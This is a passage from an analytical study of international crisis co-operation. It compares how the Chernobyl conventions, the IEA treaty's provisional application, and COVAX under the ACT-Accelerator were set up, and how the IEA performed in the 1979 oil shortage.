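The two attempts of 1986 are the best evidence for Stoiber's argument. Both followed the same accident and involved the same organization and governments, so the size of the disaster can't explain why one succeeded and the other did not get started. Narrow scope can explain the difference, because it let the Soviet government show it was co-operating without discussing its reactors.

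But a narrow scope was not enough to produce a convention in the 1960s or in 1982. Three governments formally proposed one in 1982, but governments chose guidelines instead, even though the promise was fairly undemanding. Chernobyl convinced them that this promise needed to be binding. Where the radiation went and how foreigners found out may have mattered more than the amount released. The three days of silence clearly showed the harm that a notification treaty could prevent, and Three Mile Island had provided no similar example.

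The guidelines did not exist in 1982, which further complicates the test. Officials then expected a treaty to take a long time, and they may have been right. By 1986 experts had agreed in the guidelines on what to report and on who controls a foreign rescue team, so the drafters had less to negotiate. The safety convention had no comparable text to start from. The IAEA had published voluntary safety standards for years, but these were technical documents that did not settle what a government would owe to other governments.

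The lack of enforcement, which Stoiber also mentions, probably explains less of the speed. The 1994 convention had no enforcement either and was full of the same elastic wording, yet it took almost three years from the first request to the final conference. Its drafters had more subjects to settle and no recent accident to hurry them, and the table can't separate those two causes.

On this evidence, governments wanted a treaty because of the accident, and they could finish one by September because its scope was narrow and they had a prepared text. Stoiber's claim holds for the difference between these treaties and the later ones, but not for that between 1982 and 1986.

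The narrow treaties may also have reduced the pressure for safety rules, because governments that had signed them could say they had responded to Chernobyl. Blix told reporters in September 1986 that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum standards, but eight years passed before governments agreed on a safety convention. Still, holding out for more in 1986 would probably not have helped. The Soviet Union opposed a safety convention, and no agreement on accidents would have meant much without Soviet participation. Soviet resistance weakened for reasons that had little to do with what the IAEA had adopted.

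## Starting work before ratification

Ratification usually takes years, but the IEA started work on the day its founders signed, and the notification convention was in force a month after its adoption. Governments can shorten or avoid the wait by applying a treaty before it is in force, using the powers of an organization whose founding treaty they ratified years ago, or letting a new treaty enter into force as soon as a handful of states accept it. None of these methods gives a government powers it lacks under domestic law.

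### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally end provisional application by telling the other states that it does not intend to become a party.

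Article 25 does not specify whether a state that ignores the treaty during this period breaks the law. The main attempt to fill such gaps is the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. In the Commission's view, provisional application creates a binding obligation unless the states have agreed otherwise, and a state that breaks the obligation is responsible under international law and can't use its own laws as an excuse. The guide is not binding. The UN General Assembly welcomed it but stressed that provisional application is voluntary.

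If a treaty has no clause allowing it to apply before ratification, its founders can agree to this later through a separate treaty or a conference resolution. Early application is common. According to the Commission, 48 of the 59 treaties in a collection published by the West African economic community provide for it. Britain and the European Union signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it two days later.

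The main drawback is that states can leave easily. The Commission considered requiring a fixed notice period, as treaties in force often do, but decided not to recommend a general rule. A state that leaves must still meet the obligations it has already incurred, but it takes on no new ones.

Governments may also lose interest in ratifying a treaty that is already in operation. The Commission mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that governments kept applying provisionally past their original end date.

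### The IEA before its treaty was in force

The IEA's founders expected ratification to take at least six months. Article 67 of their treaty gave each signatory until 1 May 1975 to notify Belgium, the depositary, that it had completed its constitutional procedures and consented to be bound. According to the dates in the IEA history, only Luxembourg and Japan met the deadline. Belgium took until July 1976, Italy until February 1978 and Turkey until April 1981.

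Article 68 allowed the agency to operate before ratification by requiring all sixteen signatories to apply the treaty from 18 November 1974, "to the extent possible not inconsistent with their legislation". The founders therefore didn't have to work out beforehand which laws each country would need to change. Each government had to do only what its existing laws allowed. Once the treaty was fully in force for a country, that exemption ended, and Article 66 required the country to pass any laws that were still missing.

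The agency did a lot on this basis. In 1975 its members held their first ministerial meeting, set up an information system on the oil market and agreed to raise their emergency stocks from 60 to 70 days of net imports by the start of 1976. They also promised to cut their expected imports for the year by two million barrels a day. Executives from fifteen oil companies formed a board to advise on the sharing system.

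According to the history, no member ever used its own laws as an excuse for not performing its duties. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because members never had to share oil during the fourteen months before the treaty entered into force. No government had to make drivers use less fuel or companies give up supplies, the duties most likely to need a new law.

Provisional application ended for a country when the treaty entered into force for it, when it announced that it would not consent, or when its deadline expired. To prevent expiry, the governing board had to keep extending the deadlines, usually by three to six months at a time. At that rate, Turkey, which was almost six years late, would have needed roughly a dozen extensions or more. The board usually asked a late country to explain the delay and finish ratifying as soon as it could, so the deadlines at least helped put pressure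 on governments.

A country applying the treaty provisionally could also leave much faster than one that had ratified it. Under Article 69, a full member had to give twelve months' notice and could not do so until three years after provisional application began, so no founder could leave this way before November 1978. A country that had not yet ratified could announce that it never would, and its obligations ended 60 days later. The treaty therefore gave the other members little protection if a country that had not ratified backed out during a shortage.

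The treaty's conditions for entry into force added to the delay. By 30 October 1975 six states had consented, which met one of the two conditions. The other required the consenting states to hold 60 per cent of the voting weights, and the ten that had consented by the end of the year still held less than that. This condition was met when the United States consented on 9 January 1976, bringing the total to 121 of the 148 weights.

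The threshold was reasonable for an oil-sharing scheme, which would have been of little use without the largest consumer. The founders could set a demanding threshold because they were already applying the treaty under Article 68. Without that article, the threshold would have kept the agency from working under the treaty until 1976.

### Why Japan did not need to ratify

Japan became a full member of the IEA without ratifying its treaty. It relied instead on the OECD council's decision creating the agency and the governing board's decision adopting the whole programme. Japan had belonged to the OECD since 1964, and the OECD's founding convention lets its council make decisions that bind member countries.

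Article 13(b) of the council's decision allowed a country that had signed the treaty to state in writing that the board's decision bound it. The country could then remain in the agency with the same rights and duties as the other members, even if the treaty no longer applied to it.

The history dates Japan's consent to 30 April 1975, one day before the deadline. According to the history, Japan considered itself sufficiently bound by the two decisions and saw no need to ratify as well. The Japanese government may also have been glad to avoid a separate debate in parliament, though that is a guess.

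The history is somewhat inconsistent about Japan's legal position. It describes Article 13(b) as a procedure for a country that is no longer formally a party to the treaty, yet it counts Japan among the eleven states whose consent brought the treaty into force. Japan's status did not affect whether the treaty took effect, because the other ten states held enough votes to meet the threshold.

This route is the fastest because the duties take effect the day the decision is adopted. It requires a host organization with the power to bind its members, and many organizations can only make recommendations. The host's members must also agree to use that power.

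This route also lacks the parliamentary commitment that the IEA's founders wanted from a treaty. If all sixteen countries had done what Japan did, the agency would have had the same rules, but the rules would probably have had less political support within those countries.

### A low threshold: the notification convention

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) was very easy to bring into force. Under Article 12, a state can consent to be bound just by signing, unless it signs subject to ratification. The treaty would enter into force thirty days after three states had consented, whatever their size and whether or not they had reactors.

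Three states consented to the treaty on 26 September 1986, the day it opened for signature. They almost certainly did so by signature alone, because no parliament had time to approve a text adopted that day. The treaty entered into force on 27 October.

A low membership threshold suits the duty to warn because one country's warning helps its neighbours even if most of the world has not joined. A country that promises to warn others also loses little if they don't promise the same, unlike a country that promises to share its oil.

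A treaty that enters into force among three states binds only those three. Every other state must still consent and then wait thirty days. The United States, for example, had signed subject to ratification, so the treaty did not bind it on 27 October. The duty first bound any state 184 days after the accident, and it may have taken longer to bind most of the countries with reactors.

Article 13 addresses this gap by letting a state declare, when it signs or later, that it will apply the convention provisionally. The IEA's treaty made provisional application automatic for every signatory. Leaving the choice to each state probably made Article 13 easier to accept, since a government with legal doubts could do nothing, but it also means the clause doesn't guarantee that any state will apply the convention provisionally.

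The Los Angeles Times reported that representatives of most countries with operating nuclear plants said they would voluntarily observe the convention until it took effect on 27 October. This pledge was weaker than a declaration under Article 13, which creates a legal duty. It was also due to end before many of those countries would be bound, although they may well have meant to continue observing the convention.

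The assistance convention also needed only the consent of three states and a thirty-day wait, but it took almost five times as long to enter into force. The Los Angeles Times reported the day after its adoption that many countries would need new legislation, which is probably why it took longer. The immunities for foreign rescue workers probably required legislation, since a government usually can't exempt people from its courts and tax laws without parliament's approval.

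### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013

A state can also try to apply a treaty provisionally when the treaty has no clause allowing it. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Syria then agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. It deposited its accession on 14 September. The convention would normally have bound Syria thirty days later, on 14 October, but Syria asked to apply it at once (United Nations, 2013).

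The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had not discussed provisional application. When Syria asked to apply the convention provisionally, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements it, forwarded the request to the member states for consideration. The OPCW (2013) announced this on 13 September, the day before Syria formally acceded. According to the International Law Commission, neither the member states nor the organization objected.

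The Commission cites Syria as an example of a state applying a treaty provisionally by declaration. But in the same passage it says that the other states must expressly accept such a declaration, not merely fail to object. If the member states only stayed silent, Syria's declaration would not meet this requirement. The uncertainty did little harm in 2013, because the other governments all wanted Syria to start early, but it could matter a great deal if a state later denied that it had been bound.

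Provisional application saved only thirty days in Syria's case, and Syria was also under other pressure. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan for eliminating its chemical weapons on the day it acceded, and later that month the UN Security Council ordered it to co-operate. The case is therefore weak evidence that provisional application can make an unwilling state comply, though it is decent evidence that governments will overlook the lack of a clause allowing provisional application in an emergency.

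### Yukos and the cost of a domestic-law exception

The IEA's founders limited provisional application to what each country's laws allowed. The Commission accepts such limits if the agreement states them clearly enough. One of its examples is Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign investment in energy. Under Article 45, signatories apply the treaty provisionally as far as their constitutions, laws and regulations permit.

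Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. After Russian tax claims bankrupted the oil company Yukos, its former majority shareholders took Russia to international arbitration, as the treaty allows investors to do. Russia argued that its own law did not permit arbitration of such a dispute, so it had never agreed to arbitrate, even provisionally.

The case depended on how to read the exception. Under one reading, the whole treaty applies provisionally if a country's law allows provisional application at all. Under the other, only the provisions that don't conflict with national law apply. Suppose a country's law permits provisional application in general but reserves tax disputes for its own courts. An investor could take a tax dispute to arbitration under the first reading but not under the second.

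The arbitrators chose the first reading and ordered Russia to pay tens of billions of dollars. A Dutch court preferred the second reading and annulled the awards, but an appeal court later restored them. An exception meant to protect signatories had left Russia liable under a treaty it had not ratified, and had kept the shareholders in court for years over whether the arbitrators could hear their case.

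The IEA's exception is worded much like this one and could have raised the same question. It probably never did because the IEA's treaty places duties only on governments and gives companies and individuals no right to sue. The risk is much greater for a treaty that lets private parties sue.

Drafters can reduce the risk by naming the articles that will apply provisionally, or by requiring each government to list at signature the provisions that its law prevents it from applying. But government lawyers must then check national law before their government signs, when time is shortest. The IEA's founders avoided that work by using a general phrase.

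### What an American president can promise

National constitutions can limit these shortcuts. The US constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. Presidents make many international agreements without that approval, either on their own authority or under an existing law, but they can't use such an agreement to spend money that Congress has not provided or to do what a statute forbids.

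A president therefore has considerable freedom over duties that officials can carry out by themselves, such as warning another country about an accident, attending meetings and sharing information the government already holds. Duties that fall on companies are harder. The IEA's system, for example, needs detailed supply data from competing oil companies, which American competition law might treat as collusion. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the treaty had been in force for more than fourteen years, but American companies still could not simply send their data to the IEA in Paris. According to the IEA history, the data started to arrive shortly after 17 August, when the US energy secretary gave the companies written clearance.

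Provisional application can also commit a country internationally to something its government has no power to do under domestic law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a state can't escape its consent by arguing that its government exceeded those powers, unless the violation was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Foreign governments know that the Senate must approve treaties. They would find it much harder to judge whether a president may apply part of one provisionally, so the United States might well remain bound. American negotiators therefore have good reason to ask for a domestic-law exception, despite the Yukos case.

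Governments can do some of the legal work before a crisis. Most IEA members, and perhaps all, have broad laws on energy emergencies, and some of these were not written specifically for the IEA's treaty. A government that already has such a law can take on a new international duty without waiting for parliament to pass another law.

The table matches each kind of duty with the shortcut that suits it best.

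| Kind of duty | Most suitable shortcut | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning others and sharing information the government holds | Low threshold, with consent by signature | Notification convention | Binds only a few states at first |
| Holding meetings, hiring staff and writing detailed rules | Automatic provisional application | IEA from November 1974 | States can leave quickly, and may be slow to ratify |
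| Sacrifices that make sense only if the largest countries take part | Provisional application with a high, weighted threshold | IEA oil sharing | Full entry into force waits for the largest countries |
| Duties that a host organization already has the power to impose | Binding decision of the host | Japan in the IEA | Less commitment from parliaments |
| Duties under an existing treaty that one state joins in a hurry | Declaration that the other parties expressly accept | Syria, though express acceptance is uncertain | Doubt about whether the state is bound |
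| Immunities, new spending and rules for companies | None that replaces legislation; emergency laws passed beforehand can help | Assistance convention | Delay, or disputes over what national law allows |

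## Founding a body without a treaty: the ACT-Accelerator and COVAX

The founders of the ACT-Accelerator needed no treaty, only a text about a page long that imposed no legal duties on governments, and they launched the partnership within weeks. COVAX, its vaccine arm, eventually delivered almost two billion doses. But the founders could not stop governments from buying vaccines ahead of everyone else or keeping them at home.

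### The launch of 24 April 2020

G20 leaders called for a joint effort in March 2020, and WHO (2021) describes the ACT-Accelerator as a response to that call. On 24 April WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, launched it at an online event with the president of France, the president of the European Commission and the Gates Foundation. By then nearly 2.8 million people had caught COVID-19 and at least 195,000 had died, according to CIDRAP's *WHO, partners unveil massive COVID-19 vaccine, treatment effort*.

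The United States and China did not take part in the launch, according to KFF's *WHO, European Commission, Other Partners Launch €7.5B Accelerator For COVID-19 Health Tools*. A treaty conference on sharing vaccines would have been hard to hold without them. The partnership could start anyway because it needed only willing organizations and donors.

WHO and its partners promised in their *Commitment and Call to Action* to work for fair access to tests, treatments and vaccines, and to be accountable to the world and to one another. They called the partnership "time-limited" and said it was not about "singular decision-making authority". The text has no voting rules, no procedure for joining and no target for doses. The founders asked donors for money, starting with a pledging campaign on 4 May.

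The ACT-Accelerator had no legal personality, so it could not sign a contract in its own name. WHO described it as "not a decision-making body or a new organization". In September 2020 WHO added a Facilitation Council of governments and civil society groups, led by South Africa and Norway. The council gave advice and political support but did not issue orders.

### Who did what

The founders divided the work into four "pillars" and gave each one to organizations that already knew the field. WHO's *What is the ACT-Accelerator* lists them.

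| Pillar | Lead organizations | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Global Fund and FIND | Make tests and genetic sequencing more widely available |
| Treatments | Unitaid and Wellcome | Find effective treatments and make them available |
| Vaccines (COVAX) | CEPI, Gavi and WHO | Develop, buy and share out vaccines |
| Health systems | Global Fund, World Bank and WHO | Help countries put the new products to use |

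The Global Fund normally pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. FIND is a non-profit that specializes in diagnostic tests, Unitaid funds new health products for poorer countries, and Wellcome is a British foundation that supports medical research.

Within COVAX, CEPI (the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations) supported research and manufacturing, Gavi arranged the purchases, and WHO advised on policy and on who should get the doses. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, delivered the doses, and WHO's regional office handled the Americas.

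COVAX still needed an organization to hold its money and sign its contracts. In July 2020 Gavi's board agreed that Gavi would take on this role, according to 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment*. COVAX relied on Gavi's legal status, much as the IEA had relied on the OECD's. But Gavi was used to buying vaccines for poor countries, and had dealt with many of the richer countries only as donors or not at all.

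### How COVAX bought vaccines

In the influenza pandemic of 2009, poorer countries had to wait until rich ones donated their surplus vaccine. COVAX's designers wanted to avoid a repeat by ordering for everyone at once. The fullest account of their plan comes from Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an independent evaluation commissioned by Gavi's board. The plan had four steps:

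- Countries that could afford vaccines joined as self-financing participants and paid for their own doses. Donors paid for 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment.
- Gavi combined the demand from both groups, so that it could bargain as one very large buyer.
- It signed advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a vaccine that may not yet have passed its trials.
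- As doses became available, COVAX allocated them among the participating countries under a framework written by WHO.

Joining COVAX was a form of insurance for richer countries. If each experimental vaccine has an even chance of failing, and the failures are independent, a country that orders two has a one in four chance of ending up with no working vaccine. With ten, the number COVAX eventually made deals for, the chance falls to about one in a thousand.

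The insurance was worth less to a country rich enough to order several vaccines itself. A country with five orders has only about a 3 per cent chance of getting nothing, and it does not have to share the doses.

To attract richer countries, Gavi also offered an optional agreement that let them turn down particular vaccines. Self-financing countries could aim to cover a larger share of their people than poorer countries could. Cooper and colleagues report that many people considered the optional agreement unfair, but that it brought in several influential donors, some of whom linked their cash donations to it.

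### How COVAX shared them out

Under WHO's framework, countries first received doses in proportion to their population, until each had enough for 20 per cent of its people. These doses were meant for health workers and the people most likely to die of the disease. After that, countries facing a greater threat were to have priority. In its *Recommendations for the Review of the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (2021), the advocacy group PAN criticized the 20 per cent target as too modest.

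Suppose three countries with a combined population of 100 million join COVAX, and each person needs two doses. Covering 20 per cent of the population takes 40 million doses, but the first delivery is 18 million.

| Millions, except the last row | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Doses needed to cover 20% | 24 | 12 | 4 | 40 |
| Share of the first delivery | 10.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
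| Share of people covered | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Suppose that country C is rich and has already bought 20 million doses directly from a manufacturer, enough for its whole population. For most of 2021 COVAX did not count such purchases, so C would still have received its 1.8 million. After the seventh round of allocation, in September 2021, COVAX gave more priority to countries where few people had been vaccinated. If it skipped C, A would get 12 million doses and B 6 million, which would raise coverage in both from 9 to 10 per cent.

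The improvement is small because most of the inequality comes from C's own 20 million doses. If all 38 million doses went into one pool, they would cover 19 per cent of the people in each country. The IEA's founders had agreed to something like this for oil, since their formula counts all of a member's oil, including what it produces itself. COVAX could share out only the doses it had bought or been given.

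The actual process was messier than the example. Cooper and colleagues found that no two rounds in 2021 worked the same way and that people had trouble understanding the method. They still judged the results broadly in line with WHO's principles.

### What COVAX delivered

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered just under one billion, to 144 countries. It came much closer to its target for the 92 poorer countries, which received 833 million of a planned 950 million doses. Most of the missing doses were therefore meant for other participants, many of which had other ways to get vaccines.

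Poorer countries suffered more from the timing. India received COVAX doses in January 2021. The first shipment to another country reached Ghana on 24 February, 306 days after the launch of the ACT-Accelerator. Over the next 42 days, COVAX sent 38 million doses to 100 countries. Deliveries then stayed small and irregular until the second half of the year, and most of the 833 million doses arrived in the year's last months.

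Gavi points out that the first COVAX doses reached people in lower-income countries 39 days after rich countries began vaccinating, which is an achievement because poorer countries usually wait years for a new vaccine. But the figure appears to refer to India, which was producing vaccine itself. Counted from the same date, Ghana's first shipment came after 78 days, and many countries waited far longer for a useful quantity.

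COVAX mattered most where countries had few alternatives. In 2021 it supplied 79 per cent of the doses that reached low-income countries in the donor-funded group and 38 per cent of those that reached lower-middle-income countries, excluding India. It supplied 1.3 per cent of the doses in self-financing rich countries.

By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 1.8 billion doses to the 92 donor-funded countries, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). It accounted for almost 13 per cent of all Covid vaccine distributed worldwide from December 2020 to November 2023. By the end of 2023, 57 per cent of people in the 92 countries had completed a first course of vaccination. In low-income countries, only 36 per cent had received even one dose.

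The number of deaths COVAX averted is harder to estimate. A researcher would have to model how many more people would have died without any vaccine, then guess how many of COVAX's doses each country would otherwise have got elsewhere, and the estimate depends heavily on that guess. The poorest countries may have been able to replace very few of the doses, but a middle-income country might have replaced most of them. Cooper and colleagues were not fully confident even in the simpler link between the doses a country received and the number of people it vaccinated.

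The ACT-Accelerator's first goal, in April 2020, was to raise €7.5 billion, about $8.1 billion at the time, as a first instalment. By October 2022 it had raised $23.5 billion for all four pillars, according to *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator* (Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). But Anne Beathe Tvinnereim, Norway's development minister, said that the money was insufficient and came too late, and that many people had died as a result.

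### Why the doses came late

COVAX's designers knew that rich countries would also buy vaccines for themselves, but they did not expect them to buy so much or so quickly. By the time the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through COVAX. Without those buyers, COVAX was too small to have much influence on manufacturers. It signed deals for more than four billion doses, but the deals did not guarantee early delivery.

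Low prices may have made this worse, because a manufacturer with too little vaccine for everyone has a reason to serve the customer who pays more. Cooper and colleagues count it as a success that COVAX generally paid the lowest market price for the poorer countries' vaccines, but they also advise future buyers to consider how price affects access when rich countries are competing for the same doses.

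Unlike France in the IEA's case, the governments that stayed out of COVAX had most of the buying power and much of the manufacturing.

COVAX also depended too much on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which was its most important source of vaccine for the poorer countries. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had paid to expand the institute's production so that it could supply COVAX, but in 2021 the Indian government halted exports and bought the institute's vaccine for its own population. Those doses still protected people in a country that COVAX was meant to serve, while dozens of other countries went without.

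Late money is a more doubtful explanation than the purchases by rich countries or the Indian export halt, despite what Tvinnereim said. Many donors needed months to get approval at home, so Gavi did not have enough cash in 2020 to sign very large contracts. But Cooper and colleagues could not establish that the cash shortage did much to delay the contracts, or that earlier contracts would have brought earlier deliveries.

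Supply recovered in late 2021, partly because rich countries began donating vaccine, including doses that the United States bought from Pfizer. Low-income countries complained that some doses arrived close to their expiry date. These countries also lacked money to store and administer the doses. Gavi approved $775 million for storage and administration in June 2021, but little of it had reached countries by the end of the year.

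By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted. It tried to renegotiate its orders to avoid waste, but rich countries and donors pressed it to keep taking their spare doses, which made its talks with manufacturers harder. COVAX, which had depended on donations when vaccine was scarce, was not really free to refuse them.

A treaty could have obliged governments to share vaccine or allow exports, but they seem very unlikely to have agreed to one during the shortage, just as the OECD's members would not agree to share oil in 1973. COVAX's founders had one advantage in April 2020, which was that nobody knew whose vaccine would work. Similar uncertainty had probably helped the IEA's negotiators. But rich governments could protect themselves by ordering several vaccines, so they needed the pool much less than its designers hoped.

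### Criticism of its governance, and the replies

In July 2022 Norway and South Africa commissioned an external evaluation of the whole ACT-Accelerator. The consulting firm Open Consultants carried it out in three months, using 101 interviews, 71 survey responses and 13 written submissions. Medicus Mundi (2022) reproduces a summary from The Lancet. The evaluators called the design "top-down" and said it gave donors and companies too much influence. Poorer countries, which the ACT-Accelerator was supposed to help, had no part in conceiving it.

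Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that most of the survey's respondents were satisfied with the ACT-Accelerator, while Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reported that almost two-thirds of them would not want to use the same operating model again. These findings are compatible, since people may be glad that something was improvised in 2020 and still want something better next time. Both are weak evidence because so few people responded.

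Academics had raised similar objections earlier. *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (Moon, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) described the ACT-Accelerator as a quick response to a "catastrophic breakdown in global cooperation" and argued for more participation, transparency and accountability. *2 years of the Access to COVID-19 Tools-Accelerator* (Balakrishnan, 2022) reports that Katerini Storeng, a global health researcher, pointed to the partnership's lack of a formal board or budget. Without a board, a government unhappy with the partnership as a whole had nobody to hold responsible. A 2021 review also found that outsiders were unclear about who was responsible for what, according to Devex's *A review says ACT-A should continue. Experts say changes are needed*.

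Cooper and colleagues report that COVAX was designed by a small group with a shared sense of urgency, at a time when insiders expected the pandemic to last about a year. Gavi's staff made many decisions without its board. They deliberately left out poorer countries and civil society groups at first, to finish quickly. A few donor governments, known as the "Friends of COVAX", had far more say.

COVAX's staff replied that they had to work from the top down because decisions could not wait. WHO (2022) welcomed the external evaluation, particularly the views of countries in Africa, Asia and South America, which reviewers had often missed, but also noted the study's limitations. The partner agencies published comments, and the evaluators corrected some factual errors within weeks. Gavi also objects to critics who judge COVAX by WHO's call to vaccinate 70 per cent of every population, since COVAX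 never adopted that target.

The staff's defence is fairly convincing for the spring of 2020, when a few weeks of consultation might have meant missing the first contracts. It is weaker for the rest of the year, because the ten months between the launch and the delivery to Ghana were enough time to involve the countries that would receive the vaccine.

Earlier involvement would probably not have produced many more doses, because governments outside COVAX's control caused most of the shortage. But health ministries could have warned that they would need money for refrigerators and staff before the vaccine arrived, and they might have defended COVAX more readily when deliveries were late.

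### Winding down

The founders kept their promise that the partnership would be temporary. In October 2022 the ACT-Accelerator published a plan to move from emergency work to long-term disease control. Earlier that year WHO, UNICEF and Gavi had started a separate effort to help 34 countries where fewer than 10 per cent of people were vaccinated. In the poorer countries it covered, the share of people with a full first course rose from 3 to 28 per cent by May 2023.

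When COVAX closed, countries were to provide Covid vaccine through their ordinary immunization programmes. Closing it took much negotiation over the remaining orders and the unspent money. RTI International judged the closure well planned, although some people it interviewed thought COVAX had consulted too little about how to use the money.

The external evaluators had suggested more permanent structures for developing tests, treatments and vaccines. South Africa's health minister, Joe Phaahla, wanted a "pre-arranged platform" that could provide money at once in the next pandemic. The UN Foundation's *Key Takeaways from the ACT-Accelerator* calls the partnership a "time-bound solution to a permanent challenge". The partnership's founders could set it up quickly partly because they did not ask anyone for permanent funding, but this also meant they would have to raise money and find staff again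 next time.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, while COVAX was still short of vaccine, WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. The Option Space describes the agreement as the first binding global treaty devoted to preparing for pandemics.

The agreement is supposed to address some of COVAX's problems, but its commitments are fairly weak. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that provisions on fair access to vaccines and long-term funding are either missing or not binding. WHO has no power under the agreement to enforce it, and the United States is not taking part.

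Both publications also blame the dispute over the virus's origin. Scientists could trace the fallout of 1986 to the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, but governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 passed from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory. The Option Space argues that this dispute deepened the mistrust between the United States and China and was a notable barrier to the kind of technical co-operation that followed Chernobyl. The dispute could also discourage openness in future, because a government that expects to be blamed for an outbreak has a reason to withhold samples and data.

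The dispute over the virus's origin explains less about how vaccines were shared. The ACT-Accelerator's founders launched it without knowing the origin, and they did not need to know. Rich countries that had no dispute with one another about it still bought far more than their share of vaccines. The main obstacle to completing the treaty has been disagreement about who benefits from sharing viruses, not about who caused the pandemic.

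That disagreement concerns an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. Negotiators left the details for later when they adopted the agreement. The IEA's founders had also postponed difficult details, but they could start work in the meantime. Governments cannot sign or ratify this agreement until the annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* explains.

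Developed countries want users to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* sets out the objection that nobody could then tell which companies had used a sequence and owed something in return. Developing countries would be handing over the data with no guarantee of getting vaccine, and their experience in 2021 gives them good reason to want one in writing. The negotiators also disagree about which laboratories and databases should handle the material and what counts as a benefit.

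In May 2026 the negotiators agreed that they needed more time and asked for up to another year. They met again in July and September without reaching consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for an advocacy group that follows the talks, said that some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes. At the start of November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, returned to help lead the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The annex was still unfinished on 13 November, when WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) said the aim was to complete it for the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

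## How the IEA and the Chernobyl conventions performed after the crisis

The IEA faced its first real test in the winter of 1978–79, four years after its founding. It did not use the oil-sharing system its members had built for such an emergency, and it has not used it since. Its members have instead released oil from their emergency stocks six times, and the most recent release was the largest in the agency's history. The Chernobyl conventions are harder to judge because no government has since had an accident on that scale and tried to hide it.

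### The shortage of 1979

Unrest cut Iran's oil production during 1978, and its exports almost stopped in December. Other producers made up part of the loss, leaving a net fall in supply of about 4 to 5 per cent, according to Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets*. The IEA expected a shortfall of about two million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of its members' consumption. The treaty's general measures start at 7 per cent, then about 2.8 million barrels a day, so the group as a whole never reached the threshold.

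Prices rose anyway, from $13 a barrel in mid-1979 to $34 a year later. Brookings explains that buyers stockpiled oil because they expected the crisis to get worse and feared that revolution would spread to other producers. This panic buying more than doubled the actual shortage. The treaty's threshold measured only the fall in supply, so it did not account for the extra demand.

The sharing system would probably have done little about prices even if the IEA had started it, because it moves oil between members without adding to the total. The compulsory cuts in consumption would have helped more, and governments could agree on cuts without waiting for the threshold.

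In March 1979, the IEA's governing board agreed that members would reduce their demand for oil by about two million barrels a day. The second volume of the IEA history identifies two weaknesses in this decision. It was a political commitment with no legal force, and it set a target for the group but none for individual countries. Ministers did not set import targets for each country until December, when oil prices had roughly doubled since the start of the year.

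Joachim Koenig, who co-ordinated emergency oil allocation at the IEA, thought oil companies had caused a "crisis of information", not a "crisis of volume", by telling the agency and governments too little. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A crisis of oil information* draws on classified IEA documents that set out his view. He also thought governments, especially the American one, worried too much about heating oil for the next winter and took steps that worsened the petrol shortage and pushed up prices. The US energy and justice departments disagreed, and described the American shortage as the inevitable result of lost Iranian oil.

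Lantzke had also blamed poor information for the failure of 1973, and the IEA's founders had set up a reporting system to prevent a repeat. The agency activated its emergency questionnaires early in 1979. If Koenig was right, collecting more data was not enough to calm governments that did not trust it.

### Sweden's request

Some countries lost a much larger share of their oil than the group as a whole. In May 1979 Sweden, whose shortfall had passed 7 per cent, asked the governing board to start the measures for a single country in difficulty. By 1994 this was still the only formal request any member had made.

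The board found too little support for the request and asked the secretariat to investigate further. The secretariat traced the shortage to a severe winter, a technical interruption in Soviet deliveries, other technical problems and price controls. Price controls can cause a shortage by themselves, because a company will sell its oil elsewhere if it can get a higher price. Other members could reasonably object to giving up oil to a country whose own policy was causing companies to sell elsewhere.

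In June several large oil companies said they would consider helping, at the Swedish government's request. The causes of the shortage soon began to ease, and Sweden managed without the sharing system.

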